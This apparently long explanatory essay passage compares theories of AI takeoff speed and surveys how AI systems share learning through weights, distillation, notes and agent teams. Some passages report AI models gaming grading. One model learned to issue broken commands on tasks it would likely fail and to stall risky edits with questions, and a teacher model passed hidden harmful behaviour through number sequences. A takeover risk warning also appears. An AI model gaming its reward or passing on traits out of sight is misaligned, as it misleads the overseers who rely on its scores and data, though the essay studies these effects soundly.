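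Yudkowsky agrees that progress should look somewhat different when designers aim for generality. But that doesn't mean progress will be smooth, and he complains that Christiano never says which curve to expect or why. Something can improve smoothly and still have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron sets off reactions that release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to 0.999 others on average, 22,000 neutrons dwindle to about one after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.001, one neutron becomes about 22,000. An AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold, where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average.

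The same arithmetic determines whether a skill spreads or dies out in a population. But crossing the threshold from decline to growth only leads to rapid growth if the rounds are short. Neutrons go through 10,000 rounds very quickly, whereas a round of AI research may include months of training and experiments. The example shows that a small improvement can turn decline into growth, but not how fast that growth would be.

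### Why developers might miss something simple

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, divides Christiano's argument into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If the two claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15 percent.

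These are rough guesses, and the second question sets a very high bar. Christiano's argument can hold even if developers don't pursue every such change, as long as they don't miss a very important one for long.

Ngo also considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching:

| Main explanation | Ngo's credence | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
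| These skills are of little use without better general and social skills | 40 percent | Their value could rise abruptly once other abilities are good enough |
| Natural selection didn't directly favour them | 45 percent | Supports Christiano, since developers can aim for them |
| They are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15 percent | AI could gain them quickly once it has the abilities they depend on |

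The explanation that favours Christiano has the highest credence, but the other two total 55 percent, and both make sudden progress more likely. Ngo has doubts about all three. For example, selection for language might be weak, because language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and the speaker may lie or get nothing in return. But altruism faces the same problem and has evolved in many animals, often starting among relatives. On the other hand, Ngo finds it plausible that breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills for a few thousand years would produce some.

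In Boyd and Richerson's model, natural selection barely favours imitation until imitation is already common, which gives some support to Christiano's explanation. An AI developer doesn't face that obstacle, because it can give the same ability to thousands of copies of an AI at once, along with plenty of material to learn from.

Human designers have blind spots too. Ngo points out that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Someone who had never seen cultural learning probably wouldn't have guessed how much it could help a chimpanzee. Developers also don't fully understand why a neural network works, because training sets most of its details, and this makes it easier to miss an important idea.

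A late discovery could also have a larger effect. If an idea becomes more valuable as computing power grows, finding it after a decade of growth produces a bigger jump than finding it at the start. Developers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it. If they instead train on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skills carry over to others, then, like evolution, they aren't really selecting for general usefulness.

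These points have good replies. Sudden jumps are rare in most technologies, even in fields where people overlooked important ideas. An animal has to manage everything itself, whereas people can make up for what an AI lacks, so an AI can be valuable long before it can do a whole job. Ngo ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

### Pope's bottleneck

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Animals pass on their genes almost unchanged, but most of what they learn during their lives is lost when they die. Evolution therefore produced brains that learned quickly, but nearly all of that learning was lost with each generation until human culture began to preserve some of it.

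Pope makes a rough calculation of how much difference this made. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

per generation, while evolution makes one. If only one in 10,000 of the brain's updates enters the shared culture, that is still about 120,000 per generation. Culture would therefore advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

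The calculation treats updates to a brain and to a species' genes as equally informative, although Pope thinks the brain's are probably better. Its conclusion would hold despite large errors. If culture preserved only one brain update in ten million, it would still change more than 100 times as fast as genes.

Pope finds nothing in AI development that wastes learning on this scale. In one method, an outer learning process trains an inner one, and the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but the training uses so much more computing power than the previous model's did that reusing the old computation would add little.

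Pope also doubted that OpenAI had spent more computing power on tuning GPT-4's design and training than on the final training run. But an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that, across all of OpenAI's research in 2024, about 90 percent of computing power went into experiments. Even if all those experiments had been wasted, using their computing power for training instead would have given OpenAI ten times as much for training, far less than the billionfold difference that Pope sees in evolution.

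Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible through other feedback loops. AI systems could speed up AI research, with progress rising sharply once they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out their own training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of experiments to get better at bioengineering. Pope expects both loops to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

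In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz questions that last step. AI systems that work out how to train better AI systems are doing much the same thing as people who work out how to teach others. If many copies of them could do a human researcher's work at computer speed, progress might well become orders of magnitude faster. Even a transition of a few years would be very short compared with the centuries of industrial civilisation.

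In the exchange that followed, Pope explained that a "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in general ability that also breaks the methods that had kept an AI's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions, so it means more than a fast takeoff. Pope denies that human evolution is evidence for this combination, a position compatible with much of what Mowshowitz expects about speed.

### Kulveit's objections

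The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of evolution itself. Animals pass things on without genes in many ways, including imitation, teaching, chemical signals before birth, microbes from the mother, and changes to the surroundings such as beaver dams. Some monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in parts of the monkey brain, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for learning by observation. If saving what brains learn was such an easy gain, it is odd that animals had the means for so long and made so little use of them.

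The point about mirror neurons is weak, since the macaques that Schmitt and colleagues tested failed every trial of the copying task. But the broader objection is a serious problem for Pope's arithmetic. Chimpanzees pass on some of what they learn, and if passing on one update in ten million were enough for culture to outpace genetic evolution, they should have had a takeoff too.

Pope answered that the other channels were already full. They give each generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture passes on more with each generation. This resembles Morgan and Feldman's view that open-endedness sets human culture apart, but it doesn't explain why the human channel started to grow when the others didn't.

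Kulveit suggests that culture may be a second kind of evolution, in which practices compete and spread across many brains. This evolution would have begun once practices spread faster than they died out, and then led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists. Kulveit also suggests that language may have worked like a modem on an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry far more information. In either case, a small addition could have produced a large gain, and an AI system might lack a similar addition without anybody knowing.

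Studying modern humans can't settle what started cumulative culture, because thousands of generations of living with culture have changed them. A chihuahua's loyalty doesn't show that its wolf ancestors had the same loyalty in latent form, since domestication may have produced it. Likewise, today's children are extraordinarily good at absorbing knowledge, but this ability may be a result of culture rather than its cause.

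Kulveit shares Pope's distrust of strong predictions based on human evolution, and doesn't conclude that AI will make a sudden leap. But Kulveit objects that Pope's own conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human change, and we don't know that.

### A step that happens only once

Pope's argument would be stronger if the human leap could not recur for any reason. Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that it can't, because it was a step from zero to one. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, and chimpanzees have neither. Further progress can improve on physics or biology, but it can't repeat the change from having no science to having some.

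Vinding adds that this step took place mostly between early humans and modern ones. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as modern humans, but no mathematics existed yet. Improving the design of a single machine would therefore not repeat what happened to humanity, because most of that change took place in the exchange between people and in the things they made.

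Vinding also uses chess to argue that humans are closer to the limits of ability than people suppose. On the chess rating scale, a beginner scores about 300, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates put perfect play at around 3600. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times as much computing power to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. But a player 700 points behind would win less than 2 percent of the time, so even the small range above the best humans can mean almost certain defeat for them. Chess also has fixed rules, and Vinding accepts that it may be a poor guide to other abilities.

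The first step into cumulative culture can't happen twice, but that isn't evidence against a different transition with similarly large effects. Farming, writing and experimental science all began long after culture did, and each changed what people could accumulate.

Language models illustrate Vinding's point. Ancestral apes had little ability to learn from culture and little culture to learn from, and each shortage helped perpetuate the other. A language model, by contrast, starts with an enormous amount of human writing. Any improvement in its ability to use that writing helps immediately, so its abilities should rise steadily as developers improve it. The supply of writing also grows fairly slowly, at least until AI systems add a lot to it.

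One reply is that reading may become much more useful above some threshold of understanding. A student who understands enough to choose what to study next, and to notice which books are wrong, learns much faster than one who absorbs everything equally. A model that crossed this threshold could learn much more by rereading the internet.

A model trained on everything people have written inherits human culture but doesn't necessarily add to it. If AI systems kept and improved on each other's discoveries, they could gain something that human writing alone doesn't provide. In 2023 they were poor at this. Kulveit's example is that GPT-4 could learn something new in one conversation and retain none of it in the next, much like an animal whose learning is lost when it dies.

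Pope describes how a model might build on its own work. It produces many answers, a verifier picks out the better ones, the developer trains the next model on those, and the cycle repeats. This can improve models a great deal in chess, where the rules decide who won, or in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It soon stops working where the verifier's scores no longer match real quality, and Pope thinks most important problems are like this. The world would look very different if there were an easy test for which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better. The recent breakthroughs in mathematics that changed Patel's mind fit this account, but they are weaker evidence of what AI systems could accumulate in fields without a reliable test.

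### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Neuroscience and genetics may eventually reveal whether human brains differ from ape brains in some crucial part of their design. It is easier to investigate how much AI systems would gain from sharing what they learn, because experimenters can compare groups of AI agents with and without a shared memory. The history of AI research can also show how often developers overlooked a simple improvement and how large the jump was when they found it.

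Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. For example, how long the human takeoff seems depends on the timescale it is compared with. If the six million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees' correspond to ten years of AI development, then the 300,000 years of modern-sized brains correspond to six months, and the time since the first farms to about a week. Yudkowsky reads the record in roughly this way, treating 10,000 years as an "eyeblink" in evolutionary time.

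But we can't infer that scale from the human case. At 25 years per generation, 300,000 years is 12,000 rounds of teaching and learning. If each round took AI systems six months, 12,000 rounds would take 6,000 years. At an hour each, they would take about 16 months.

People also disagree about how much one example should count. Suppose we begin with a 30 percent chance that intelligence in general has a threshold that will make AI leap ahead as humans did. If the human leap was certain given such a threshold but only 10 percent likely without one, learning that it happened should raise our estimate to 81 percent. If the leap was 50 percent likely without a threshold, the estimate should rise to only 46 percent. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain with or without a threshold, because culture removed such a large bottleneck. If so, the estimate should stay close to 30 percent.

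Christiano makes a similar point about changing selection, since the more plausible that explanation was in advance, the less we can learn about intelligence from the human leap. Mowshowitz objects that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, we would surely expect AI to develop more gradually too. Pope's estimate is right only if we are confident that we know what caused the human leap, and Kulveit gives good reasons not to be. The human case is therefore probably some evidence for a sudden leap in AI, though weak.

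### Why a gradual takeoff could still be dangerous

Ruling out a sudden leap would not show that AI is safe. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest. No point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The piece discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year.

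More time helps only if people use it. Pope expects the feedback loops in AI to allow experiments on weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Mowshowitz replies that safety methods that work on the weaker systems may fail on the stronger ones. Yudkowsky doubts that people would respond adequately to warning signs. He gives the example of Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments did not build many more vaccine factories. Vinding thinks a sudden takeoff by one project is unlikely, but he also rejects complacency about AI.

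Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual, but in November 2026 he warned of a high risk that AI will take over within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that training rewards AI models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. That could happen a little at a time, without a sudden leap in ability.

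## How AI systems pass on what they learn

AI systems can pass on what they learn in four ways. Developers can copy a model's weights, combine the weight changes from many copies during training, or train one model on another's output. An agent can also leave text or code for other agents to use.

### Copying and pooling weights

Copying a model's weights passes on even skills that nobody could put into words. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes, and copying the file costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), calls such a model "immortal" because it can run on different pieces of hardware. This requires digital computers, which use a lot of energy and are hard to manufacture. Brains use far less energy, but the connections in each person's brain work only with that person's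 neurons.

Copying a model's weights copies all of its knowledge and all of its faults. A developer usually can't extract just the model's knowledge of chemistry and add it to a model with a different design.

Identical copies of a model can learn from different data and then share the results. Each copy calculates a change to its weights that would reduce its errors on its own batch of data. The copies then average these changes and all apply the average, so they stay identical and each benefits from data that only one of them processed. Developers routinely train large models this way. The method requires matching copies and fast connections between them, and averaging can dilute unusual lessons. If only one copy in a thousand processes a rare case, its change counts for only a thousandth of the average.

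Hinton argues that pooling lets digital systems share knowledge far faster than people do. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits each time they average their changes. He puts a human sentence at roughly 100 bits, according to the blog Jason vs the Noise (2026). One exchange would then carry as many bits as ten billion sentences, which would take about 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds, day and night.

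But this compares message sizes, which may be very different from how much anyone learns. A footnote in Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* divides the size of Llama 3, a 70-billion-weight model, by the 15 trillion tokens of its training text, which gives 0.075 bits of storage per token. At that rate, if copies of the model pool what they learned from ten million tokens, the lasting gain averages at most 750,000 bits. That equals 7,500 of Hinton's 100-bit sentences, or about ten hours of talk. A trillion bits is roughly the size of the whole model, which took 1.5 million times as many tokens to train.

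People don't remember everything they hear either, so this estimate is as rough as Hinton's. Digital copies still have a large advantage, mostly because many of them can learn at once and pool the results often.

### Learning from another model's output

In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different design. Sometimes it learns only from the teacher's text. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. For example, if the teacher answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, the probabilities also show how likely it was to answer "Sydney".

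Distillation takes more computation than copying, because the teacher has to produce the examples and the student has to train on them. It also loses more, because the student will learn little about a topic, such as knots, if nobody asks the teacher about it.

These losses can build up when each model learns from the one before. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text the previous one had written. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

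When AI models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare material disappears first. A phrase that occurs once in a thousand sentences has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand, and if it is absent, a model trained on that sample cannot recover it. Small human populations can lose rare skills for a similar reason. Models degraded much less when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation's training.

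Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues noted in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that experiments showing collapse usually discarded the old data at each generation. They kept it instead. In a simple mathematical case, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, each generation's new data are a smaller share of the total, and the errors they add shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These sum to at most π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.65 times that of the first generation. Experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same pattern.

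Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who discard the original human data, which they have little reason to do. Preventing collapse keeps a model from getting worse, but the model needs good new data to improve.

Distillation can also pass on more than the developer intended. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent. In a similar experiment, a teacher model trained to behave badly passed on some of its harmful behaviour through numbers alone. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers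 carried a pattern that only a closely related model would pick up. A developer who uses one version of a model to train the next could therefore pass on a fault that inspecting the data would not reveal.

### What an agent learns on the job

What a model learns in use normally doesn't enter its weights. Kulveit saw this limit in GPT-4, and it is still the main one on today's systems. Even telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. An agent that spends an afternoon working out how a company's database is organised holds that knowledge in its *context*, the text it can consult while it works. The knowledge outlives the session only if someone or something writes it down and a later agent retrieves it, or if the developer trains a model on it.

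Developers have several reasons not to update a model's weights continually. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach a model to be racist. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) emphasises the loss of certification, since benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to a particular set of weights. New training can also damage old skills.

Models are also slow to learn from a single experience through training. In Patel's example, each token in context adds 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits that the weights can hold per training token. A model can therefore use a detail in its context after seeing it once, but may need many examples to learn it through training. However, a longer context takes up more memory.

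Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field currently treats *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning after release, largely as a matter of managing context. This can work well within one setting. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a series of related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one code repository, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Across 109 tasks in four settings, the model succeeded 28.8 percent of the time without a record of its earlier attempts and 49.4 percent with the best record-keeping method. Updating the model's weights as well raised this only to 51.6 percent.

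Agents that had the records looked things up less, but often skipped inspecting the current task or checking their work. The weight updates partly corrected this, so the updates may have improved how the model used the records more than they added to the model's knowledge.

Results are weaker when the work changes. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that change an agent's notes, instructions or code but not its weights. By the end of a series of tasks, the average gain was between 1.4 and 3.7 percentage points. In one series, agents first had to ask users for missing details, then moved on to tasks where nothing was missing and unnecessary questions counted against them. A method that rewrote the agent's instructions gained 15.5 points on the first kind of task during practice, but kept only 2.5 of them after the second.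 A method that retrieved relevant notes kept 4.5 of its 12.5 points.

More elaborate memory doesn't necessarily help. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that leaving past experience in the model's context worked better than using systems designed to manage memory.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of work, with 120 professional tasks of five levels each. Agents must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels build on earlier ones. The best of 17 systems, which used Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of levels and finished 23.3 percent of tasks. An agent with a constant 75 percent chance of passing each level would pass about 46 percent of levels and finish 24 percent of tasks. The best system's scores are therefore close to those of an agent that doesn't improve from level to level, though if later levels are harder, the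 scores could hide some learning.

One company, the code-editor maker Cursor, does update a model's weights from everyday use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on billions of tokens of user interactions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, while it says most developers release a new model only every few months. In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 percent.

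The training signal also rewarded some bad habits. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers found and fixed both problems, but systems that pool lessons quickly still need a good test of which lessons are worth keeping.

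Composer learns a fairly uniform job from a huge number of people. Patel argues that one user's session contains too little data for this kind of training, even though a human could learn plenty from it. One possible solution is self-distillation, which trains a model to answer without its notes as it would have answered with them. Patel imagines agents using this method by the end of 2027 to store what they learned from a week's work in their weights. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added a form of self-distillation to records of earlier attempts, it helped in some cases but not in others.

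### Sharing notes between agents

Written notes are the easiest way for different models to learn from each other, since the models don't need matching weights. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a shared store of successful attempts by more than 30 models. When an agent reached a point in a new task that resembled one in the store, it could retrieve the next few steps another agent had taken. On simulated household chores, the average success rate rose from 47 to 55 percent, and it reached 64 percent with a ranking system that had learned which excerpts helped. On website tasks, it rose only from 18 to 20 percent, or about two more tasks out of 88.

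Success on the household chores rose steadily as the store grew, but success on the website tasks dipped at intermediate sizes, perhaps because the store then held many plausible excerpts but too few good matches. Variety may have mattered too. Three producers supplied 98.6 percent of the household store, yet nearly a third of the excerpts agents retrieved came from the other 31. But the first round of retrieval selected excerpts by similarity, so this doesn't prove that the rarer excerpts were more useful.

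Sharing is harder between agents that work for different people, because a good procedure may come mixed with one person's preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed ShareMem, which shares procedures but keeps each user's preferences separate. In web navigation, sharing raised the success rate per step by 4.10 points when an agent had no experience of the website. The gain fell to 1.30 points when the agent's own memory covered about half of the relevant sites, and to −0.13 points when it covered nearly all of them.

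A bigger pool could even be worse. In three coding tests, ShareMem's method of revising and deleting notes left shared pools of 40, 17 and 1 entries. A version that only added notes ended with 462 to 493 entries and scored 1.2 to 6.6 points lower. Agents could retrieve only five entries at a time, so near-duplicates may have crowded out better advice. Pool size may not fully explain the lower scores, because the add-only version also wrote its notes without looking at the existing ones. Quality also mattered. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts on the web tasks, the success rate with sharing fell by 5.9 points.

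Even accurate notes have limits. Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, write down what went wrong and hand the instrument to another beginner. Models may have to learn some skills through changes to their weights.

### From human learners to machine copies

The models of human culture depend on a few quantities, and each has a rough equivalent for AI:

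| Quantity | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission fidelity | Learners miss or change part of a skill | Exact for copied weights, partial for distillation and notes |
| Number of learners | Depends on population and contact | Depends on chips and on who has access to the weights or notes |
| Length of a generation | Years of childhood or apprenticeship | Seconds to read a note, hours to months to train new weights |
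| New ideas | Luck, recombination and gradual improvement | The same sources, plus large numbers of automated trials |
| Choosing what to keep | Judgement, prestige and practical results | Verifiers, user feedback and human review |
| Variety | Different lives, skills and places | Often low, because copies share the same weights |

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines AI generations lasting only minutes, because a system could copy and edit its own code. Generations that short are plausible for small changes to code or notes, but not yet for changes that require a large training run.

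Exact copying prevents losses but, as Henrich's equation implies, adds nothing new, so improvements must come from elsewhere. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the bottleneck in AI is shifting from absorbing data to producing new data. For example, a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result, so someone had to do the experiment.

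Suppose a community of people and a group of AI agents each start with 100 useful techniques. In each round, the people find 12 new ones but fail to pass on 10 percent of what they had. Their stock levels off at 120, where gains and losses are equal. If the agents also find 12 per round but lose nothing, they have 700 after 50 rounds. If they think so much alike that they find only one new technique per round, they have 150.

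Now suppose that the more inventive agents also produce 88 useless techniques in each round, and that their verifier wrongly accepts a quarter of them. After 50 rounds they have 1,100 useless techniques as well as the 700 useful ones, because copying preserves both equally well. People with an equally poor test would never have more than 220 useless techniques, because they would forget some of those too, although useless techniques would make up about the same share of their total. ShareMem's better results with a small, edited pool suggest that deliberate forgetting can help machines too.

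Easy sharing makes variety harder to maintain. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that where innovation takes a lot of effort, imitators can do better than innovators, which leaves less and less worth imitating. A developer that controls all the copies can preserve variety by assigning some of them to explore, giving them different training data or notes, or delaying sharing so that they don't all follow the first success, which is what the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's virus game. But each of these measures reduces the immediate benefit of pooling what the copies learn.

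## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Sharing makes up for this drawback only if agents that build on each other's work get further than the same agents working separately. That is hard, because making several independent attempts already raises the chance of success. If one agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of five separate agents will solve it. A team of five has to beat 41 percent without using more computing power before anyone can credit its success to sharing.

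In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues made this kind of comparison with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Programs that could also learn from earlier generations did better than programs that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. All of these programs learned their tasks from scratch. Language models start with much of what people have written, so the newer question is whether groups of them can add to it.

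### Small models that check each other's work

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a system called POLIS around four small models with one to four billion weights each. In each round, the system generates problems of suitable difficulty and the models solve them independently. All the other models check each solution, which is discarded if any of them rejects it. The models then rank the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. After 1,024 solutions have accumulated, every model trains on them.

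POLIS raised the models' average scores on three mathematics tests and one science test by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. Most of that gain didn't depend on the group, because models also improve when they train alone on generated problems and solutions. POLIS beat the best of six such methods by only 2.9 to 6.5 points. Zhuang doesn't say how much computing power each method used, and the checking in POLIS requires some. The gains were also small on the hardest test, a set of American competition problems, where the best of the four models rose from 7.0 to 10.2 percent.

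The more revealing tests removed one part of POLIS at a time. The four models averaged 41.5 percent before they started and 54.8 percent with the full system. They averaged 45.5 percent if they didn't train on the solutions they had kept, and only 37.8 percent without peer checking, apparently because training on each other's unchecked work made them worse than they had been at the start.

Peer checking fails when models share a misconception, because they will approve the same wrong answer. Using different models probably reduces this problem. A mixed group improved faster than groups of similar-sized models and levelled off at a higher score.

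### Teams against the same agents working separately

Agents can also build on each other's work during a single task, without any change to their weights. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared folder for posting results, failures and code. The agents had no assigned roles, but each was instructed to start with a different approach and to adopt another agent's approach only if it had clearly better results.

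One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar grid games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table compares each team with the same number of agents working separately, and counts a game as solved by the separate agents if any one of them solved it.

| Number of agents | Solved by separate agents | Solved by a team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
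|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 percent | 4.6 percent | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2 percent | 8.0 percent | 33 |

None of 64 lone agents solved a game called LP85, but teams of five solved it in 65 percent of trials. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at least once, and LP85 and one other game account for over four fifths of their successes.

The teams produced about twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, so the table is not quite an equal comparison. But separate agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three to match its success rate, and 4.9 times as many as the team of five. Park and colleagues also gave a lone agent as many moves on LP85 as a whole team, and it did no better than 10 percent. When they divided one agent's moves among five teammates, the team did worse than the lone agent, because each agent needs enough moves to find something worth sharing.

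Teamwork still helped less than using a better model. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do well on these games.

The advantage also appeared on the hours-long task of writing a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, while the best of 60 lone agents, with the same total working time, scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894.

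A simple model explains why sharing can help so much. Suppose a task requires ten improvements in a row, and each takes an agent an hour on average to find. A lone agent then needs ten hours on average. Among four separate agents, the fastest finishes after about seven hours, because it has to make all ten improvements itself. If the four share each improvement as soon as one of them finds it, each step takes only 15 minutes on average and the team finishes in two and a half hours. (These figures assume that the chance of a discovery is the same at every moment.) More generally, if *X*ᵢⱼ is the time agent *i* needs for step *j* of *m*, the two finishing times are

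separate agents: the smallest of the sums *X*ᵢ₁ + *X*ᵢ₂ + … + *X*ᵢₘ

team: the smallest *X*ᵢ₁ + the smallest *X*ᵢ₂ + … + the smallest *X*ᵢₘ.

The team can't take longer if sharing takes no time and the agents can recognise an improvement. If the agents copy each other so closely that four of them amount to only two independent searches, the team needs five hours instead of two and a half. If the task has only one step, the team has no advantage.

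Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is closer to that last case, because agents often can't tell how well they are doing until the end. Lone agents succeeded on 52.5 percent of the tasks, teams of two on 60.7 percent and pairs of separate agents on 62.4 percent. This comparison slightly favours the separate agents, because they got credit if either answer was right, while outside a test somebody would have to choose between the answers.

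### A ratchet, step by step

Park and colleagues also asked four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to write the smallest program that could correctly read at least 99.4 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits. They had 96 hours. These were some of the steps:

| Agent | Change | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use one set of image filters nine times instead of storing nine sets | 5,329 |
| 3 | Shrink the part that scores the digits, with a bypass for lost information | 3,120 |
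| 4 | Shrink that part further and widen the bypass | 2,790 |
| 2 | Shrink it again and store most of its numbers as one of five values | 1,983 |
| 1 | Combine agent 2's version with more compact filters | 1,959 |
| 2 | Change the order of some stored numbers | 1,957 |

Agent 1's first idea, comparing each image with typical digits, was not accurate enough. Its second idea was so much better that the other three agents adopted it within ten minutes, then worked on different parts of it.

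Agent 3 worked on the part of the program that turns 128 measurements of an image into ten scores, one for each digit. It first reduced these measurements to eight, but this lost too much information. It then let five of the original measurements bypass that step, which restored the accuracy. Agent 2 later reduced the eight to six, but the program then took up more space because the new numbers were less repetitive and so compressed badly. Limiting them to five possible values solved the problem.

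After agent 1 made its filters more compact, its program was 1,993 bytes, longer than the team's best at 1,970. If the agents had abandoned every version that fell behind, they would have lost the compact filters. Instead, agent 1 combined them with agent 2's design and took the lead. Partly connected human groups had the same advantage in the virus game, where a less successful path included an ingredient that everyone eventually needed.

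The smallest program from the four separate agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. The team kept each improvement and started the next from it, and its program ended up much smaller than any the separate agents wrote. But the winning program read 9,941 of the 10,000 test images correctly, only one more than required. The agents could submit as many versions as they liked, so some of the last few savings may work only on those images.

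### Why progress levels off

Sharing work doesn't keep agents improving indefinitely. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone agent, four separate agents, and a team of four that could see each other's programs and scores, giving each setup the same amount of money. All used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four automatically scored programming tasks. Progress usually levelled off well before the money ran out, although the separate agents kept improving on one task.

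As the record of past attempts grew, the agents made smaller changes. On a task to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible, lone agents ended 532 of 763 turns without producing anything to test. One reached 1,710 cycles and wrote, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration". It later got down to 1,644, and a team eventually reached 1,077.

Three times during each run, Tan and colleagues deleted the team's conversations and every program except the best one, then started four fresh agents from that program. With these resets, the team outperformed the separate agents by 10 percent on average and the lone agent by 22 percent.

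That result mixes the effect of forgetting with the effect of teamwork. To separate them, Tan and colleagues took set-ups that had already stalled on one task and either let them continue or made them forget:

| Set-up | Further gain if it continued | Further gain if it forgot |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 1.6 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Four separate agents | 1.9 percent | 7.0 percent |
| Team of four | 1.4 percent | 9.2 percent |

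Runs with forgetting also cost little more than half as much, because the agents no longer had to process a long history. The team's lead over the separate agents after forgetting could easily be chance, since there were only three runs of each kind and the results varied widely. The evidence for forgetting is therefore better than the evidence for teamwork. But the gains from forgetting shrank with each reset. In the main runs on the same task, the first reset led to a gain of 11.2 percent, the second to 4.8 percent and the third to 1.7 percent.

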